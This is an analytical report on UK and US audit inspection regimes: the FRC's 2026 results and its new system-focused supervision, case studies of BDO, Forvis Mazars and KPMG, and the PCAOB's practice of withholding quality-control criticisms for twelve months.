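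The bodies inspect a different kind of work: audits of private companies, charities, pension schemes and smaller companies on AIM, London's junior stock market. Their grades have different names and definitions, and their inspections differ in timing and extent. The group of firms also differs, because ICAEW, which inspects these audits at the six largest firms, did not visit BDO this year. Without BDO, the FRC's figure for the largest firms would be 79 of 89, or 89%, which would close most of the gap with 92%.

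Outside the largest six firms, a wide gap remains between the bodies' figure, also 92%, and the FRC's 46%. The FRC suggests that this may partly reflect the size and complexity of PIE audits, which is plausible, since a firm can audit a family business well and still struggle with a listed insurer. The bodies' inspections may also be less searching, and so distinguish less well between strong and weak firms. Both sets of inspectors would need to grade the same files to decide between the two explanations.

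The results of the firms' own inspections are also hard to compare, because each firm defines its own categories and a firm that grades itself strictly looks worse than one that does not. In their internal grades for 2025, BDO and PwC each put 89% of their audits in the top category, which made them joint second among the six firms. KPMG had the lowest share, at 66%. The FRC says it has not verified any of these results.

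### A report that is "not intended for the direct comparison of firms"

The FRC states that its review is not intended for the direct comparison of firms. It also says that audit committees may find the review helpful in a tendering process, when a company invites firms to compete for its audit. The 2025 edition suggested more directly that committees use it to think about which firms to invite, which involves comparing them. The FRC also compares firms itself. It plots five years of results for the six firms on the same axes and remarks that BDO's results continue to be lower than those of the other largest firms.

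The two positions can be reconciled if "comparison" means ranking. An audit committee can reasonably ask BDO why half of its inspected audits fell short two years running, but the gap between 95% and 90% is not a good reason to prefer KPMG to EY. The descriptions of findings are more useful for a tender than the percentages. For example, the invented engineering group from the previous section has accounts that depend on the value of businesses it has bought. Its audit committee would see that inspectors had reported weaknesses in how all six of the largest firms audited impairment. It could not avoid the problem by choosing one of these firms over another, so it would do better to ask each team exactly how it would test a growth forecast.

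The FRC publishes a separate set of ten audit firm metrics for committees that want figures, and says they are comparable across the twelve largest firms (FRC, 2025). They include partners' involvement in audits, staff workload and turnover. Firms supply them voluntarily.

A plain warning against comparison will not have much effect on people who have a decision to make. Printing the counts and the intervals next to the percentages would help more. The counts are already in the appendices, and the intervals take a few minutes to calculate.

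### Fewer graded inspections from 2026

While inspectors were finishing the 2025/26 cycle, the FRC was rethinking how much weight to put on grades. In 2025 it acknowledged a perception that its regulation was "over-indexed" on inspection scores. In March 2026 it published a statement on supervision that puts firms' systems of quality management at the centre instead. The new approach began in April 2026, with a trial year for the twelve largest firms.

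The FRC now assesses each firm's importance to the market and the risks in its audit business. All firms get a baseline of supervision, and those with identified risks get more. Firms that consistently do good audits will have fewer graded inspections. The FRC is also introducing three kinds of ungraded inspection to supplement the graded ones. Follow-up inspections check whether an audit team has fixed a problem that inspectors found earlier, and thematic inspections look at one topic across several audits. Corroboratory inspections, which the FRC is still piloting, test whether a firm's internal inspections are reliable.

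In 2026/27, the FRC plans to carry out 17 graded inspections at Deloitte, 16 at EY, 15 at KPMG and 18 at PwC. The total is 66, compared with the 80 it selected the year before. Each of the four firms will also have one follow-up inspection. BDO will have four follow-ups, two thematic reviews and more graded inspections than the baseline for a firm of its kind.

The corroboratory inspections could be the most valuable addition. In their latest reviews, the six largest firms inspected about 650 of their own audits, over six times as many as the FRC did. If the FRC could establish how reliable each firm's internal grades are, outsiders would have a far larger sample to judge the firms by.

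The FRC dropped the five-year target for inspecting FTSE 350 audits at the same time. The target came from a recommendation by the Competition Commission, a former competition regulator, which wanted companies to have more information about audit quality. The FRC argued that it now publishes much more than it did then, and that the target belonged to a system built around individual inspections. It had already stopped working to the target before it consulted on dropping it. In 2024/25 it inspected 47 FTSE 350 audits at the six largest firms. At that rate, it would take more than seven years to cover 350 companies, even with no repeat inspections. Dropping the target therefore changed less than it seemed to, although shareholders in these companies can no longer expect an inspection within any set period.

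Public reporting has become shorter. Until 2025 the FRC published a separate report on each of the six largest firms, but the appendix to its annual review has now replaced these. The FRC has also dropped its official "tiers" of firms because the market was treating them as a league table. It still publishes more about some groups of firms than others, so readers can see where the boundaries are.

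### The case for relying on systems

The FRC made the change partly because audits at the largest firms have improved since 2018 and a new standard requires firms to evaluate their own quality systems every year. Resources were the other reason. In the FRC podcast *In Conversation* (2026), chief executive Richard Moriarty gave "the blunt answer" that the organisation faced another year without extra staff and would have to do less of some things to do more of others.

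There is a good argument for looking at systems. Twenty inspections reveal little about the other 200 or 300 audits at a large firm, whereas the way the firm trains and supervises its staff affects all of them. Anthony Barrett, the FRC's head of supervision, compared the approach to auditing, where an auditor who has found a client's controls to be reliable can test fewer transactions.

The comparison also shows a weakness in the FRC's plan. An auditor who cuts back on testing transactions is expected to keep testing the controls, but where the FRC has confidence in a firm's system, it plans to cut back both its graded inspections and its inspection of the system, and to concentrate on what has changed. A firm that kept following the same procedures with less and less care might go unnoticed for some time. A good system also does not guarantee good audits. In July the FRC reported that progress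 with systems at the largest firms was not yet always producing consistently good work on individual audits. Its supervisors will still assess every firm's risks each year, which should catch a sharp decline but might miss a gradual one.

Fewer graded inspections will also make the published percentages less informative. If 14 of KPMG's 15 graded audits next year have a positive result, the interval will run from 70% to 99%, compared with 76% to 99% now. The loss is modest, but the samples were already too small to distinguish most of the firms from one another.

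### What firms, users and professional bodies wanted

The FRC consulted on these changes in August and September 2025. Its summary of the responses does not show how many people took each view. Nearly everyone supported more attention to quality systems, and most disagreements were about inspection and publicity.

Audit firms accepted that public reporting had value but worried that the press would misread it, and that worry has some basis. The review's table of findings lists impairment at 49% in a column headed "% of inspections with findings". This means that 49% of the inspections that covered impairment produced a finding on it, but a hurried reader could think that about half of all inspections did. A clearer heading would be a better remedy than withholding the table.

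The FRC's plans so far do not support smaller firms' fear that it would turn its attention to them if it inspected the largest firms less. The FRC says the smallest PIE audit firms will have narrower inspections, and some are already under a lighter regime while they work with the regulator to improve their systems.

Users of audits wanted more explicit indicators and comparisons, and stressed that inspections of individual audits give them assurance from someone other than the firm. Their need is strong because they have no other independent source. But more comparative tables based on 15 or 20 audits per firm would mainly make readers more likely to see differences that do not exist.

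The professional bodies wanted the regulator to publish less. ICAEW's *The FRC's Future Audit Supervision* (2025) asked it to stop publishing inspection scores for named firms and to report only on the market as a whole. ICAEW has an interest in the matter both because it represents accountants and because it inspects them. It argued mainly that grades encourage a firm to dispute every finding instead of learning from its mistakes, and that "naming and shaming" discourages firms from starting to audit PIEs.

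The point about disputes is plausible, because much can depend on whether inspectors call a weakness a key finding. But ICAEW offered no evidence of how often this happens, and a firm would have reason to dispute a low grade even if it were never published, because the grade goes to the client's audit committee and can lead to enforcement. The argument about new entrants is weaker. The FRC publishes a percentage by name only for the six largest firms, so a small firm taking on its first listed client would not get one. The prospect of a published percentage if it grew might deter it, but compliance costs and difficulty recruiting staff, which smaller firms themselves mention, seem more immediate obstacles.

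ICAEW's proposal would also have hidden BDO's result, the most reliable in the review. A market-wide total would have counted BDO's seven poor audits among 24, and no company could have known to ask BDO about them. If small samples are the problem, it would be better to keep publishing differences of forty points but stop drawing attention to differences of five.

The FRC kept the names and the grades, so ICAEW did not get what it asked for. Users did not get the kind of explicit indicator they wanted either. During the consultation, the FRC had raised the possibility of one, a red, amber or green rating for each firm's quality system. ICAEW was cautious, warning that such ratings could be subjective and could push firms towards identical systems. The July review does not include them. The FRC publishes each firm's verdict on its own system and adds its main criticisms, but says it does not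 judge whether that verdict is accurate. As supervision shifts from audits to systems, readers are therefore losing some of the numbers without gaining an independent overall verdict in their place.

The FRC is considering a separate appendix for each of the twelve largest firms in 2027. The six smallest of these had eight graded inspections between them in 2025/26. If a firm has only one inspection a year, its share of positive results can only be 0% or 100%, so nearly everything useful in the smaller firms' appendices would have to be in the text.

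## How three firms responded to published results: BDO, Forvis Mazars and KPMG

The FRC publishes results by firm partly because it expects this to improve audits. It has publicly called results unacceptable at several large firms, including KPMG in 2018, and BDO and Forvis Mazars (then Mazars) in 2022. The three firms' results have since diverged. The table uses the grade counts in the FRC's 2026 review. Each entry gives the number of positive results out of the audits inspected, with the number of grade 4 audits in brackets.

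| Inspection year | BDO | Forvis Mazars | KPMG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021/22 | 7 of 12 (4) | 4 of 8 (3) | 16 of 19 (0) |
| 2022/23 | 9 of 13 (2) | 5 of 9 (0) | 14 of 19 (1) |
| 2023/24 | 5 of 13 (2) | 4 of 9 (1) | 17 of 19 (0) |
| 2024/25 | 7 of 14 (4) | 9 of 10 (1) | 18 of 20 (0) |
| 2025/26 | 7 of 14 (1) | 7 of 10 (0) | 19 of 20 (0) |

### BDO: five years of criticism

In its overview of the largest firms, the FRC (2022) said that BDO and Mazars had grown too fast, without adequate controls over quality, by taking on risky audits that other firms were dropping. It increased the number of audits it inspected at both firms.

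BDO spent heavily in response. According to the FRC's *BDO LLP Audit Quality Inspection and Supervision Report 2023* (2023), the firm had hired 400 more audit staff and 18 partners from outside the firm since the start of 2022, and put £8 million into its central audit quality team. It also tightened its control over which clients it took on and kept, linked staff bonuses to audit quality, and set up a specialist centre to help teams audit revenue. Nine of the 13 BDO audits inspected that year had a positive result. But the FRC reported key findings in five areas, all of which had also been problems the year before.

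The improvement cannot have been a response to the FRC's criticism of July 2022. The inspected audits covered accounts with year-ends between December 2020 and March 2022, so BDO had finished nearly all of them before the FRC published its overview. In 2023/24, inspectors reviewed the first audits that clearly came after the overview, and only five of 13 had a positive result.

The FRC's *BDO LLP Audit Quality Inspection and Supervision Report 2024* (2024) then warned that the regulator might take stronger action, possibly using its powers over the registration of PIE auditors, if it saw no improvement in 2025. Reuters' *Accountants BDO and Forvis Mazars told to 'urgently' improve in Britain* (2024) explained that this could mean barring BDO and Forvis Mazars from auditing listed companies. BDO said it was "deeply disappointed", and its senior partner began a review of what was holding its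 results back. Later that year the firm elected a new managing partner, who took over with a new leadership team.

In the next round, BDO's share of positive results rose from 38% to 50%, but its number of grade 4 audits doubled to four, a number the FRC called "unacceptably high". The FRC's *BDO LLP Audit Quality Inspection and Supervision Report 2025* (2025) criticised the firm's audits of revenue for the sixth year running. Inspectors also revisited six audits to check whether BDO had fixed earlier problems, and found that it had not done enough about many of them.

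It is hard to tell whether the FRC carried out its threat. The FRC said in 2025 that it had taken "appropriate regulatory measures" but did not say what they were, and it keeps most registration conditions private. BDO still audits PIEs. Removing it would have been difficult because large companies already have few firms to choose from, and the FRC had said it wanted BDO to succeed, citing its "strategic importance to the market". A firm in that position has less reason than a small one to fear losing its registration.

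In 2025/26, half of the 14 BDO audits inspected again had a positive result, although only one got grade 4. The FRC acknowledged some improvement but called the level of recurring findings "unacceptable". In BDO's *ARAQ (Annual Review of Audit Quality) report* (2026), its head of audit said the progress was encouraging but there was more work to do.

#### The eleven audits that got special measures

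BDO had also tried to improve particular audits while they were still under way. In 2025/26 the FRC reviewed eleven audits in which the firm had made specific changes under a targeted plan. Four still required improvement, compared with seven of the 79 audits the FRC inspected at the Big Four.

The measures may still have helped. If the eleven audits were all among the 14 that the FRC graded, all seven of BDO's positive results came from those eleven and none from the three without special measures. Chance alone would produce a split this uneven about one time in ten. BDO also presumably chose which audits to support, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

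BDO has other evidence that it is improving. No audit that had its enhanced reviews while in progress got grade 4, and the share of audits in the top category of its internal inspections rose from 67% in 2024 to 89% in 2025. More than half of the audits in the 2025 internal round were for periods ending in December 2024 or later, after BDO had introduced the enhanced reviews, so the internal results may show an improvement that the FRC's older sample mostly missed. But BDO's own reviewers may instead have become too generous. In 2023 the FRC thought the closeness of BDO's internal results to its own might be a sign of greater rigour, and the two are now 39 percentage points apart. The next FRC inspections should help to show which explanation is right.

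#### Clients and fees

BDO's larger clients do not seem to have left because of the criticism. According to the FRC's figures, BDO had 15 audits of FTSE 250 companies (the 250 largest after the top 100) in 2021/22 and 26 in 2025/26. Its FTSE 100 audits rose from none to two. Some of these companies may have been existing clients that grew into the index. But if BDO's reputation had collapsed, it would probably have lost such clients, since they can most easily find another auditor.

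The number of BDO audits within the FRC's scope fell from 270 in 2022/23 to 206 in 2025/26. This is weak evidence that clients were leaving the firm, because BDO was trying to control its growth and had been reviewing which audits to give up. Its total audit fees rose by 34%, from £324 million in 2022 to £433 million in 2024, and its fees from PIE audits rose by 37%. Total audit fees rose by 36% at Forvis Mazars and 24% at KPMG over the same period. The fee figures end too early to show any effect of the 2025 report, and they do not separate higher prices from more work.

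Over five years of public criticism, BDO got new leaders, spent much more on quality and ended up with fewer regulated audits. The FRC also credits it with a better system of quality management. But seven of its 12 results were positive at the beginning and seven of 14 at the end.

### Forvis Mazars: a quick rise and a dip

Between 2021/22 and 2023/24, Forvis Mazars had a record much like BDO's, and 13 of its 26 inspected audits had a positive result. The FRC's *Forvis Mazars LLP Audit Quality Inspection and Supervision Report 2024* (2024) contained the same warning about registration powers that BDO received. The FRC acknowledged that the firm had strengthened its central systems, but thought it should have paid more attention to the teams doing the audits to get quick results.

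The firm had begun to do so in October 2023, when it introduced an Audit Quality Transformation Plan, which included reviews of audits in progress and panels to discuss the risks on particular audits. The plan came too late for the audits in the 2024 report, which covered financial years ending between July 2022 and February 2023. The next year, nine out of ten audits had a positive result. The FRC's *Forvis Mazars LLP Audit Quality Inspection and Supervision Report 2025* (2025) called this an encouraging sign that the plan was working, but said it was too soon to speak of a trend.

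Forvis Mazars's share of positive results then fell to 70%, but the FRC did not regard this as an overall decline. The regulator said the firm could now move from transforming its audits to making them consistent, and planned nine graded inspections for the following year instead of ten. The firm called the results a second consecutive year of positive outcomes.

The FRC's reading is reasonable, but it was less careful with the same firm's small numbers two years earlier. In 2024 the number of positive results fell from five out of nine to four out of nine, and the FRC called the results "worse than the prior year". In 2026 the number fell by two and the FRC played it down. The low level of the 2024 results was a better reason for concern than a fall of one audit, which was not a good reason at all. Over the last two years combined, 16 of 20 audits had a positive result, compared with 13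 of 26 in the three years before. Chance could produce a difference that large about one time in sixteen, so the improvement is probably real.

Forvis Mazars achieved this while its number of audits within the FRC's scope rose from 81 in 2022/23 to 101 in 2025/26, though it may have exchanged difficult clients for easier ones. Its quality system still has weaknesses. In 2026 the FRC criticised understaffing in the team that checks the firm's independence from its clients. It also found that the firm lacked adequate support for its claim, in its transparency report, that severe deficiencies in the system had not affected its audits.

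### KPMG: a slow recovery

In June 2018 the FRC said the quality of KPMG's audits had suffered an "unacceptable deterioration". Half of its inspected FTSE 350 audits needed more than limited improvements, up from 35% the year before, according to Accountancy Age's *FRC reports an “unacceptable deterioration” in KPMG audit quality* (2018). Across all its inspected audits, 61% of results were positive. The FRC blamed the firm's previous leaders as well as its auditors, in a passage quoted in Daily Maverick's *Accounting standards*. The FRC also criticised the other Big Four firms, and its *Big Four Audit Quality Review results decline* (2018) told all four to act swiftly.

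KPMG became the first firm the FRC put under special supervision, as Reuters' *KPMG audits show 'unacceptable deterioration', to be first to undergo special supervision* (2018) reported. The FRC decided to inspect 25% more KPMG audits the following year and to hold the firm's new leaders to account for improving them. KPMG had already started its own improvement programme in October 2017, eight months before the public criticism. It gave audit teams more support and challenge, and increased central monitoring of audits in progress.

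The firm was already under pressure. Its client Carillion had collapsed in January 2018. A week before the inspection results came out, the FRC had fined the firm £3.2 million over its audit of Quindell, an insurance technology company, as International Accounting Bulletin noted.

A year later the FRC said KPMG's results had improved. It kept up the extra scrutiny until the firm could show that the improvement would last. But in 2020/21 only 59% of inspected audits had a positive result, slightly fewer than in 2018. The share rose to 84% the following year, which the FRC said was "not yet a trend". It fell to 74% the year after, and has been 89% or higher in each of the last three years. If the 2018 criticism caused the recovery, it took several years.

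Other inspections show less improvement. In KPMG's internal inspections, 64% of audits were in the top category in 2021 and 66% in 2025. ICAEW found five of eight smaller audits satisfactory in its latest round, after passing all ten the year before. That sample is tiny, but KPMG said the audits that ICAEW criticised did not routinely have support from specialists outside the audit team. KPMG may therefore have improved the audits that the FRC inspects more than the rest. Putting the most support into the largest and riskiest audits would be sensible, but it would make 95% an unreliable guide to the standard of KPMG's audits in general.

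### False documents in two KPMG inspections

Inspectors rely on the written record, so auditors who did not record their work have a reason to create the evidence afterwards. KPMG staff did this in two FRC inspections, one of the audit of Carillion's 2016 accounts and the other of the audit of Regenersis, a technology services company, for the year to June 2014.

In July 2022 a disciplinary tribunal found that KPMG staff had given the inspectors false and misleading documents in both cases. During the Carillion inspection, they created meeting minutes and a spreadsheet and passed them off as part of the original audit work. The tribunal fined KPMG £14.4 million, reduced from £20 million because the firm had cooperated and admitted misconduct. It also severely reprimanded the firm and ordered an independent review of how it handled inspections. The partner who had led the Carillion audit was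 fined £250,000 and excluded from ICAEW for ten years. In 2023 the FRC separately fined KPMG £21 million over the quality of the Carillion audits.

KPMG discovered the deception itself and reported it to the FRC, which counts in the firm's favour but also suggests that the inspectors had not noticed. Published grades are only as reliable as the audit files that inspectors review. One safeguard is to check whether auditors changed a file after they signed their opinion, and the FRC reports weaknesses in this area. In 2024/25, for example, it found that Forvis Mazars had kept too little evidence of such changes in two audits, though it did not suggest that anyone had been dishonest.

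Senior staff at KPMG's separate American firm, helped by people they had hired from the PCAOB, obtained confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect and improved some of the files before the inspectors saw them. The SEC fined the firm $50 million in 2019 for this and for staff cheating on training exams.

Publicity may have been one reason the Carillion team deceived the inspectors, because a low grade would have reduced KPMG's published share of positive results. But the inspection took place in 2017, before the FRC had singled out the firm, and even an unpublished low grade could have led to an investigation and harmed the careers of those involved. The team would therefore still have had reasons to lie if results had been kept private.

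### What publication could have caused

While the FRC was publicly criticising the three firms, it was also inspecting more of their audits and following their improvement plans closely, and it could open enforcement cases. The firms also learn of the inspectors' findings privately before the public does. BDO said in 2024 that it had begun extra measures as it became aware of that year's results. KPMG and Forvis Mazars began their main improvement programmes months before the FRC's harshest public criticism of them.

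The timing also suggests that publicity did not have a quick effect. When the FRC threatened to use its registration powers in July 2024, Forvis Mazars had already finished most of the audits that would take its results to 90%. The audits inspected in 2025/26 were the first that the threat could have influenced much. In that year BDO had the same number of positive results as before, and Forvis Mazars had two fewer. Both had fewer grade 4 audits, but the numbers are too small to attribute much of this to the threat. Earlier reports may still have had a slower effect, and firms may take more care every year because they know the FRC will publish their results.

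Fines explain little of the change in the firms' results. *Regulator flags BDO's 'unacceptable' audit issues for fifth year in a row* (Harris-Davison, 2026) reports that the FRC fined BDO £6.5 million, reduced to about £5.8 million, over a senior manager who had created false audit evidence between 2015 and 2019. The FRC imposed that fine in November 2025, after BDO had finished the audits in the table. KPMG was fined before and during its recovery, so the fines may have helped, but its results also worsened in some of those years.

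BDO's experience shows that investment alone was not enough. Direct help for audit teams while they work seems to be the most promising measure. The FRC says reviews of audits in progress contributed to the positive results at Forvis Mazars. BDO's specially supported audits seem to have done better than its others, and KPMG attributed its poor ICAEW results partly to a lack of such support. A firm could adopt this measure because of bad publicity, a supervisor's private demand or its own concern about its audits.

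A more troubling explanation is that the firms' clients changed. In 2022 the FRC saw some of the largest firms giving up risky audits, which then went to firms with a worse record on that kind of work. It did not name the firms. Such moves can raise the stronger firms' published results and lower the weaker firms' without any firm auditing better or worse. Publishing results could encourage this, since dropping a difficult client is an easy way for a firm to improve its score. KPMG had 240 audits within the FRC's scope in 2023/24 and 178 two years later, according to the FRC's *KPMG LLP Audit Quality Inspection and Supervision Report 2025* (2025), while its fees from PIE audits rose. But its results had already reached 89% by 2023/24, so the later drop in audits cannot explain most of its recovery.

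BDO's record is good evidence that public criticism, closer supervision and heavy spending can together fail to raise a firm's results for years. Forvis Mazars and KPMG improved under the same treatment, but neither case shows that publication was the reason. Showing that would require comparing them with similar firms whose results stayed private. No such comparison is possible among the UK's largest firms, because the FRC began publishing reports on all of them at almost the same time.

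## The US rule that keeps quality-control criticisms secret for a year

In Britain, the FRC publishes its main criticisms of a large audit firm's quality system whether or not the firm has begun to fix them. In the United States, a firm can keep such criticisms private permanently if it deals with them within 12 months. The PCAOB publishes the rest, which are usually years old by the time they appear.

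### What an American inspection report contains

Every year the PCAOB inspects the firms that regularly audit more than 100 companies with publicly traded securities. It inspects smaller firms at least once every three years. Each inspection leads to a report on the firm. The PCAOB, in its description of its 2026 inspection procedures, divides the public portion, Part I, into three sections:

- Part I.A covers audits in which the firm lacked sufficient evidence for its opinion when it gave it.
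- Part I.B covers other breaches of PCAOB standards or rules, such as failing to tell the audit committee something the standards require.
- Part I.C covers apparent breaches of the rules on independence from clients, including some that the firm found itself and reported.

The PCAOB names the audit firm but refers to each audited company by a letter and, usually, its industry. In the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026), for example, Issuer A is a consumer staples company. Deloitte had not tested any controls over the accuracy of the prices that some of the company's business units used to record revenue, and one of its samples was too small. This is more detail than the FRC publishes about most individual audits, but Issuer A's shareholders cannot tell that the criticism concerns their company.

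The PCAOB doesn't grade audits, and it warns that its reports are not a "balanced report card or overall rating tool". Since 2020 it has sorted the audits in Part I.A into those where the auditor's opinion turned out to be incorrect, and the rest by whether they had one deficiency or several. As with a low grade from the FRC, a Part I.A deficiency does not necessarily mean that the accounts are wrong. Inspectors can read the auditor's files and the company's public disclosures, but they have no direct access to the company's managers or its books.

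Part II contains the inspectors' criticisms of the firm's quality control. Inspectors look at how the firm's leaders run it, how it pays and promotes partners, which clients it accepts, how it uses the work of foreign affiliates, and how it monitors its own audits. They also ask whether deficiencies in individual audits have a common cause.

Suppose inspectors find three audits in which the team accepted management's growth forecast without testing it, as the auditor of the invented engineering group did. The PCAOB would describe the three failures in Part I.A. If the inspectors traced them to training that never taught staff how to test a forecast, that criticism would go in Part II. The public would read about the three weak audits but not about the training, which may have weakened many other audits. Readers could not safely guess that the training was at fault, because the PCAOB tells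 them not to infer a quality-control criticism from any number of deficiencies in Part I.

### What the Act requires and what the Board chose

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the PCAOB to publish its inspection reports "in appropriate detail", but section 104(g)(2) makes an exception for quality control. Under the text in GovInfo's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, the PCAOB may not publish any part of a report that deals with criticisms of a firm's quality-control system, or potential defects in it, if the firm addresses them to the Board's satisfaction within 12 months of the report's date. The Board cannot know in advance which criticisms a firm will address, so it withholds all of them at first. The SEC and the appropriate state regulators receive the report from the start.

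Some of the other secrecy comes from the Board's own decisions. *Seeing Through the Regulatory Looking Glass*, a 2020 speech by PCAOB Board member J. Robert Brown, explains that the first Board chose to leave out the names of audited companies and to say nothing about quality control in Part I, although the Act forbids only criticisms and potential defects. The PCAOB's first reports on the Big Four, in 2004, had included some observations on the firms' quality-control systems. The Board dropped these because it feared that describing a system without mentioning its defects would mislead readers.

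Brown thought the Board could overcome that difficulty, but the original worry seems sound, because a description with every criticism removed would look like an endorsement. His case for naming companies is stronger. An American auditor does not have to tell its client's audit committee about a deficiency that inspectors found, whereas the FRC sends its report to the committee's chair. The Board could change this without waiting for Congress.

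### From draft report to release or permanent secrecy

In August 2026, the PCAOB (2026) posted materials that its staff had prepared for a council of outside advisers. Staff slides from the PCAOB include a worked timetable for a firm that it inspects every year. With the procedural steps filled in from the Act and the PCAOB's own guidance, it runs as follows:

1. Between April and August 2025, inspectors review audits of accounts for the year to 31 December 2024. If they think they have found a deficiency, they discuss it with the firm and then set it out in a written comment form, to which the firm can reply.
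2. The PCAOB sends the firm a draft report. The firm can respond in writing, and the PCAOB can revise the draft. It attaches the response to the final report, leaving out anything confidential.
3. The final report carries the date 31 March 2026, and the 12 months run from then. A firm that still disagrees with the findings has 30 days to ask the SEC for a review.
4. The PCAOB aims to publish Part I by 30 June 2026.
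5. By 31 March 2027, the firm has to show what it has done about each quality-control criticism.
6. The Board decides whether it is satisfied. The staff's proposed target is four to nine months after the firm's deadline, so between the end of July and the end of December 2027.
7. If the Board is satisfied, the criticism stays secret permanently. If it is not, the firm has another 30 days to ask the SEC for a review, which is also private. The PCAOB publishes the criticism unless the SEC overturns its decision.

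Even if the PCAOB meets its target and the firm does not appeal, the public will see the criticisms 31 to 36 months after the year-end of the audited accounts. The Act sets no deadline for the Board's decision, which in the past has come between four months and three years after the firm's statutory deadline. A three-year wait in this example would push publication to March 2030, more than five years after the year-end.

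### What counts as fixing the problem

The PCAOB's inspection staff evaluate what the firm has done, and their division's director makes a recommendation. The Board then decides on each criticism separately. It looks for "substantial, good-faith progress" towards the relevant objectives, as quoted in the PCAOB's *Discussion Draft Staff Guidelines for Developing a Satisfactory Remediation Plan*, so a firm can satisfy the Board without having solved the problem.

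The PCAOB's *Additional Insights on the Remediation Process* (2023) lists the five criteria that the staff use:

- **Change:** whether the firm is doing something different from what it did before.
- **Relevance:** whether the action addresses the criticism and, where necessary, its underlying cause.
- **Design:** whether the action is suitable and broad enough to work.
- **Implementation:** how much of it the firm put into operation within the 12 months.
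- **Execution and effectiveness:** whether the action has worked or, if it is too early to tell, whether it should.

A firm can get credit for work that could not be finished within a year if the firm has a plan with milestones and evidence that the work has started.

Suppose the PCAOB criticises two firms because their auditors accept growth forecasts too readily. The first firm sends a reminder and repeats last year's training, which a third of its auditors miss. The second interviews its audit teams and learns that they often receive forecasts only days before they have to sign. It moves this work earlier, has every team use a new form to compare forecasts with past results, and has experienced partners check the form during the audit. Under the PCAOB staff's criteria, the second firm would probably pass and the first would probably fail.

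The PCAOB's *Analysis of Satisfactory and Unsatisfactory Remediation Determinations*, another 2026 staff paper, shows a similar pattern in real cases from 34 firms. Firms generally did well with mandatory new working papers, training that nearly everyone attended, and checks on audits in progress. One unsatisfactory response was a bare assertion that all staff exercised due professional care. Another was a course for the seven partners who review colleagues' audits, only two of whom attended. Firms were far more likely to get a satisfactory determination on a new criticism than on a repeated one. For repeated criticisms, the staff expect a different approach and rarely accept training alone.

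The staff treat later inspection results as relevant but not conclusive. A firm with a strong plan can pass even if inspectors find the same weakness again, and good later results do not make up for a badly designed plan. This is partly because a change made in the tenth month may not affect the next audits that inspectors read. So when the Board is satisfied, it is mainly judging the firm's efforts, and its decision is weaker evidence that the firm's audits have improved.

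The PCAOB staff give no overall pass rate in their analysis, and outsiders cannot calculate one because the PCAOB publishes a list of the firms that failed but keeps the number it criticised secret. It inspected more than 160 auditors of public companies a year, by Brown's figure from 2020, and has said it is "not unusual" for a report to criticise several aspects of a firm's system. It releases criticisms of far fewer firms than that, so most criticisms may well end in a pass. But some of the gap will come from firms that had no criticisms and from cases still awaiting a decision. Readers cannot tell a firm with nothing to fix from one that has fixed its problems or is privately contesting the Board's decision.

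### Deloitte in October 2011

For years, the PCAOB released quality-control criticisms only of smaller firms. On 17 October 2011, it released criticisms of a Big Four firm, Deloitte, for the first time, according to Treasury & Risk's *PCAOB Faults Deloitte on Audits* (2011). They came from an inspection of Deloitte's American firm between March and November 2007. The original report was dated 19 May 2008 and concerned audits of 2006 accounts, according to *Oversight board faults Deloitte audits* (2011). The public version issued in 2008 left out nine pages, by CFO's count.

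In those pages, inspectors wrote that in "too many instances" the support for important parts of an audit consisted of management's own views, including in work on estimates, investments and income taxes. Accounting Today's *PCAOB Unseals Deloitte Criticisms* quoted their suggestion that this might be partly because the firm's culture tolerated too little critical analysis. The inspectors acknowledged that Deloitte's leaders had made positive changes, but questioned whether the audit staff had accepted the need for them.

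The inspectors also criticised how Deloitte supervised audits, trained its staff and dealt with its foreign affiliates. One problem, according to Compliance Week, was that if Deloitte's internal inspections found faults at a foreign affiliate, the American partners who relied on that affiliate's work would not hear about them unless the affiliate's home regulator had raised them too. A client with large foreign operations would have had good reason to ask about this in 2008, but had no way of knowing the problem existed.

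Deloitte's chief executive, Joe Echevarria, replied that the firm had "complete confidence in our professionals and the quality of our audits". He added that there would always be areas to improve and that Deloitte had been investing in its practice. He had taken the job in April 2011, nearly two years after the deadline for fixing the problems.

The PCAOB's *Board Statement Regarding Publication of Inspection Report Quality Control Criticisms* cautions that releasing the criticisms reflects a judgement about the firm's progress in the 12 months after the report. The release does not rank the firm against others or cover later improvements. For Deloitte, those 12 months ended in May 2009. The Board would not explain what had happened between then and October 2011, or say whether the firm had asked the SEC for a review.

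### Deloitte and Grant Thornton in February 2025

On 3 February 2025, the PCAOB (2025) released withheld criticisms of 11 firms, including Deloitte and Grant Thornton. The criticisms of those two firms came from inspections in 2021. According to Thomson Reuters, it was the fourth year running that the PCAOB had found problems with parts of each firm's quality-control system.

Deloitte's problem was that many of its staff did not report their personal financial relationships. Auditors may not hold certain investments in companies that their firm audits, so Deloitte requires its people to report what they own and checks a sample of them. In the year to December 2020, 20% of the partners and principals it checked had failed to report financial relationships, as had 33% of the managing directors and managers, even though they all had to certify twice a year that they were following the rules.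 In the three earlier rounds, the rates were 26%, 34% and 25% for partners and principals, and 38%, 29% and 39% for managing directors and managers. Partners had improved somewhat by the end, but the rates were still high in both groups. Some of the unreported holdings may have been allowed, but the firm cannot check holdings it doesn't know about.

The PCAOB criticised Grant Thornton's testing of companies' internal controls, its reliance on data and reports, and its supervision of audits. Inspectors had found weaknesses in its control testing and supervision in all four years. Grant Thornton and Deloitte both replied that they were investing in new technology and better controls. Deloitte said it had begun a "multi-year journey" to improve the reporting of personal holdings, which would include a system to identify conflicts in real time.

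The original reports on both firms were dated 4 November 2022, according to the PCAOB's notice of their publication. The delays in the two cases compare as follows:

| | Deloitte, 2007 inspection | Deloitte and Grant Thornton, 2021 inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Date of report | 19 May 2008 | 4 November 2022 |
| End of the 12 months | 19 May 2009 | 4 November 2023 |
| Release of criticisms | 17 October 2011 | 3 February 2025 |
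| Report to release | 41 months | 27 months |
| Part of that delay after the 12 months | 29 months | 15 months |

Deloitte's figures on personal holdings covered a year that ended 49 months before the public saw them. The reports on the other nine firms in the 2025 release were between 27 and 35 months old when published. In every case, more than half of the delay between the report and its publication came after the firm's deadline, during the private process that followed the year of secrecy set by Congress.

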